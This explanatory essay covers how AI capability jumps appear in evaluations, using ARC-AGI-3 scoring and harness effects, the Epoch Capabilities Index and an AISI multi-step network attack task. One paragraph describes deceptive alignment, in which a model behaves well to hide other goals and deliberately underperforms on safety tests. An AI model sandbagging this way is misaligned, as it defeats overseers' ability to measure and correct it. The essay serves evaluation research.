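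- A model can write convincing dialogue for a con artist without deceiving its users. The probability of a text about a behaviour isn't the probability of the behaviour.
- There are many ways to break into a computer. The log probability of one written-out attack could stay very low in a model that would find another.
- The prompt may fail to bring out an ability that the model already has.

On a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies, for example, PaLM models of every size scored about 50% with standard prompts, no better than chance. When Suzgun and colleagues (2022) prompted them to reason step by step, scores rose smoothly with size from about 45% to nearly 100%. The flat curve was a result of the prompt, so a forecast based on it would have started from a wrong estimate of what the current models could do.

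Fine-tuning is a stronger way to bring out a hidden ability, so Snell and colleagues' method is attractive for safety work. They name deception, biological risks and malicious software among the abilities policymakers would want to know about in advance. But the method needs hundreds of worked examples of the dangerous task and produces a model that is better at that task. Developers could use the method under tight security for a short list of abilities.

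Evaluators can also break a task into steps and test each one separately. Suppose an attack needs five independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 20% of the time. It completes the whole attack about once in 3,000 attempts, which a normal test would miss, but 100 attempts at each step would show the 20% clearly. If the success rate per step then rose to 60%, the whole attack would succeed 8% of the time. Evaluators who tracked the steps would have warning of this increase. However, they have to know what the steps are, and a model might find a route that skips some of them.

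These forecasts also assume that the model performs as well as it can on the test. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide different goals. If a model deliberately underperformed, its measured success rate would be too low, and sampling 100,000 answers wouldn't correct the error. Evidence from inside the model might help, as it did for parity and modular addition, but in those cases researchers already knew which algorithm to look for.

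Evaluators can only find untested abilities by looking more widely. They can give models open-ended tasks and examine what the models do, instead of only marking answers to fixed questions. This may catch an ability soon after it appears, when it is still unreliable. It won't give the advance notice that OpenAI had for GPT-4's coding score, because there are no scores from weaker models to extrapolate from.

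## Steep benchmark gains in the models of 2026

One of the steepest gains of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. The best model scored 0.50% at release, and the record reached 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. The model that set the September record scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around it. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, kept rising by about 14 to 15 points a year.

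### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, as the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Official scores for commercial models come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

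A model's score for each level it finishes is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h*, the human baseline, is the median number among the people who finished that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes five times as many earns 4%. The testers stop the run at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

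This is partly a threshold metric, because unfinished levels score zero. The squaring bends the curve further, as does the rule that a player must finish each level to reach the next. In an invented example, successive models finish more levels of a five-level game and waste fewer actions.

| Chance of finishing each level | Actions compared with the human baseline | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
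| 20% | 4 times as many | 0.1% |
| 40% | 3 times as many | 0.8% |
| 60% | twice as many | 4.8% |
| 80% | 1.5 times as many | 20.4% |
| 95% | the same | 83.0% |

The chance of finishing a level climbs in nearly even steps, but most of the rise in the score comes with the last one.

Real models may improve less evenly than this. Before the launch, the foundation expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newest models show "a more binary-like pattern" in which a model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out how a game works. In one setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If that pattern is general, the squaring has little effect on the best models' scores, which mostly reflect how many levels they finish. But Astra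 almost always succeeded in that setup, so its results are weak evidence about models that fail more often.

The scoring rules changed soon after the release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the original version, in which the baseline was the second-best of ten players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then led with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The foundation's April revision put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The revision made the baseline easier, but something else must also have changed, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. These differences are tiny next to the July record of 30%, but they make growth rates unreliable, because that record is 120 times Opus 4.6's original score and 60 times its revised one.

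### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The next table gives four results from ARC Prize's standard setup. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% | 7.3 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 22.4 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 4 |

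Each gain is larger than the last when measured in points but smaller when measured in odds, and the largest gain in odds came while the score still looked close to zero. A benchmark score isn't a probability, so the odds are only a rough guide, but they show that the acceleration depends on the measurement scale, as it did for belief curves.

The low scores are also coarse. Finishing the first level of a five-level game at human speed adds 0.12 points to the total, so a score of 0.50% equals about four such levels. The foundation made first levels easy on purpose, and a program that acts at random can occasionally finish one. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July blog post by Alberto, gives two more scores from the flat stretch, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Alberto added that if the line on the chart continued, models would saturate the test before the end of the year. That was a good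 forecast, but he made it after the score had started to rise.

Comparing these models by date varies more than one thing at a time, unlike comparing models by size or training steps. The gaps between the dates range from two weeks to more than three months, the models come from two companies, and the amount of reasoning differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had time to run Opus 5 on these games only at its "High" setting, while Astra's 62.7% came from its maximum setting.

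Later models may also have trained more on games like those in the test. The foundation had published three of the games in a preview in July 2025, and developers can generate similar ones to train on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, and cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those tests' colour numbering although the prompt had not mentioned it. It made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such training but can't rule it out. None of this shows that Opus 5 or Astra trained on such games. If they did, part of the rise would come from a change in the training data.

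By November, several models had scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It omits the setup used for each score. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the 99.9% result rather than the 62.7%, so the November scores probably aren't comparable with those in the table.

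The same list shows that scores on other tests can be a poor guide to scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Different setups could explain some of that last gap. For the rest, either the ARC-AGI-3 games need a skill that the older puzzles don't, or a small difference in general ability makes a very large difference to the score.

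### The same model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that passes each frame of a game to the model, sends the model's actions back to the game and controls how much of the history stays in the prompt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

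OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 frames if each cell of the grid takes one character. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old history raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

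OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect on the private games when it ran its own tests of Astra in September.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

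At maximum effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 36 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between Astra and Opus 5. Astra's weights were the same in both columns, so a gain this large doesn't require a change to the model.

The effect makes sense if the games test in-context learning, because a model can then keep what it learns about a game only in its prompt or in the reasoning that the harness preserves. When a harness deletes some of this information, the model has to work out the same rules again, and each wasted action lowers the score. ARC Prize observed that Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact notation that it made up as it played. These notes resemble the in-context representations in the graph-tracing task, but they are written down, so researchers could test their effect directly by scrambling them halfway through a game and counting the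 extra actions. Comparing the two harnesses is a cruder test, because they differ in both reasoning and compaction.

After the launch, many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The jump from Sol to Opus 5 two weeks later may not be an entirely fair comparison either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

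ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The gain in the Standard harness is large, but a step function is a discontinuity, and a few widely spaced scores can't establish one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.00%, between Opus 5 and Astra, although ARC Prize's results list doesn't state the harness.

### A steady index

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks very different over the same months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds it from scores on 41 benchmarks. Models that have taken several of the tests link them together. If the same models do worse on one test than on another, it counts as harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on harder tests. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a logistic curve, which has the form

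expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's index, *D* is the index at which the expected score is 50%, and *s* is the steepness of the curve.

A steady rise in *C* can therefore produce a flat and then steep curve on a single test, and *s* determines how steep. Data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* allow a rough estimate of *s* for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 nano, with an index of 138.81, scored 8%, and GPT-5 mini, with 141.96, scored 19%, so *s* is about 0.3. At the frontier's usual pace, scores would then rise from 10% to 90% in about a year.

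The log odds of the best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 5.8 between March and September. The index would have risen by about 6.5 points in that time at its usual pace, so *s* is about 0.9 and the same climb takes about four months. The next table applies the formula with those two values.

| Index relative to the 50% point | Expected score, *s* = 0.3 | Expected score, *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
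| −6 | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| −4 | 23.1% | 2.7% |
| −2 | 35.4% | 14.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 64.6% | 85.8% |
| +4 | 76.9% | 97.3% |
| +6 | 85.8% | 99.6% |

So the index and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't contradict each other, since a general ability that grew at a constant rate could have produced both. The estimates of *s* can't confirm that it did, because they come from two models in one case and from the start and end of a series in the other.

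A test's design may explain why scores on it rise steeply. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a test made of equally hard questions is very sensitive to differences in ability, but only over a narrow range. A test with a wide mix of difficulty covers a broader range but is less sensitive at any one point. The foundation kept only games that people could finish and that random play almost always failed, which may have left games of fairly similar difficulty for models.

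The index is smooth partly because of how Epoch builds it. If one of 41 equally weighted tests leaps from 1% to 99% while the rest stay still, their plain average rises by only 2.4 points. The index isn't a plain average, but it dilutes a leap on one test in a similar way. The formula can also fit a sudden jump on a test without any model's index having to leap. If every model below some index fails the test and every model above it passes, a very large *s* can fit those results.

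A single index also can't represent uneven skills. Another LessWrong post, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse. The post therefore replaces the single index with four. A model could gain suddenly on one of the four while the overall index barely moved.

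However, a sudden gain on most tests at once would still give a new model a much higher index, because results from older models help determine the difficulty assigned to each test. The steady trend is therefore some evidence against an abrupt general improvement in 2026, but hardly any against abrupt gains in particular skills.

### A task with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores models on a 32-step task in a simulated computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, finished the whole task in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10.

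If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and one failure ends the attempt, the success rate per step is the 32nd root of the completion rate, as in the exact-match formula. This gives 96.3% for the earlier version of Mythos and 98.4% for the later one. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate.

Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, which would let it finish the whole task in about 22% of attempts. But it would also average 16 steps if it always completed the first 16 and got stuck on the 17th, in which case it would never finish. The average alone doesn't show whether a model is slightly unreliable at every step or lacks a single skill.

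The Mythos results have the same ambiguity. If 31 of the steps were certain to succeed, the success rate on the remaining step would have doubled from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, a model may be able to retry a failed step, and an early mistake may make later steps harder. A record of where each attempt stopped would be much more informative than a per-step success rate calculated as the root of the completion rate.

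Ten attempts are also too few to establish that the later checkpoint is better. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% with 6 in 10. The corresponding intervals for success per step are 91.9–98.7% and 95.9–99.6%, so any per-step rate from 95.9% to 98.7% is compatible with both results. If both checkpoints had a true completion rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

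The Mythos checkpoints are at least two versions of one model. Opus 4.6, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra are separate models, which may differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and amount of reasoning. Any of these differences could produce a gap between their scores, so even a large gap is not evidence that a circuit or representation formed abruptly in one of them. Developers could look for such a change by testing closely spaced checkpoints of a single model on the same games in the same harness. They would need to record finished levels and action counts separately and examine the model's activations at each checkpoint.
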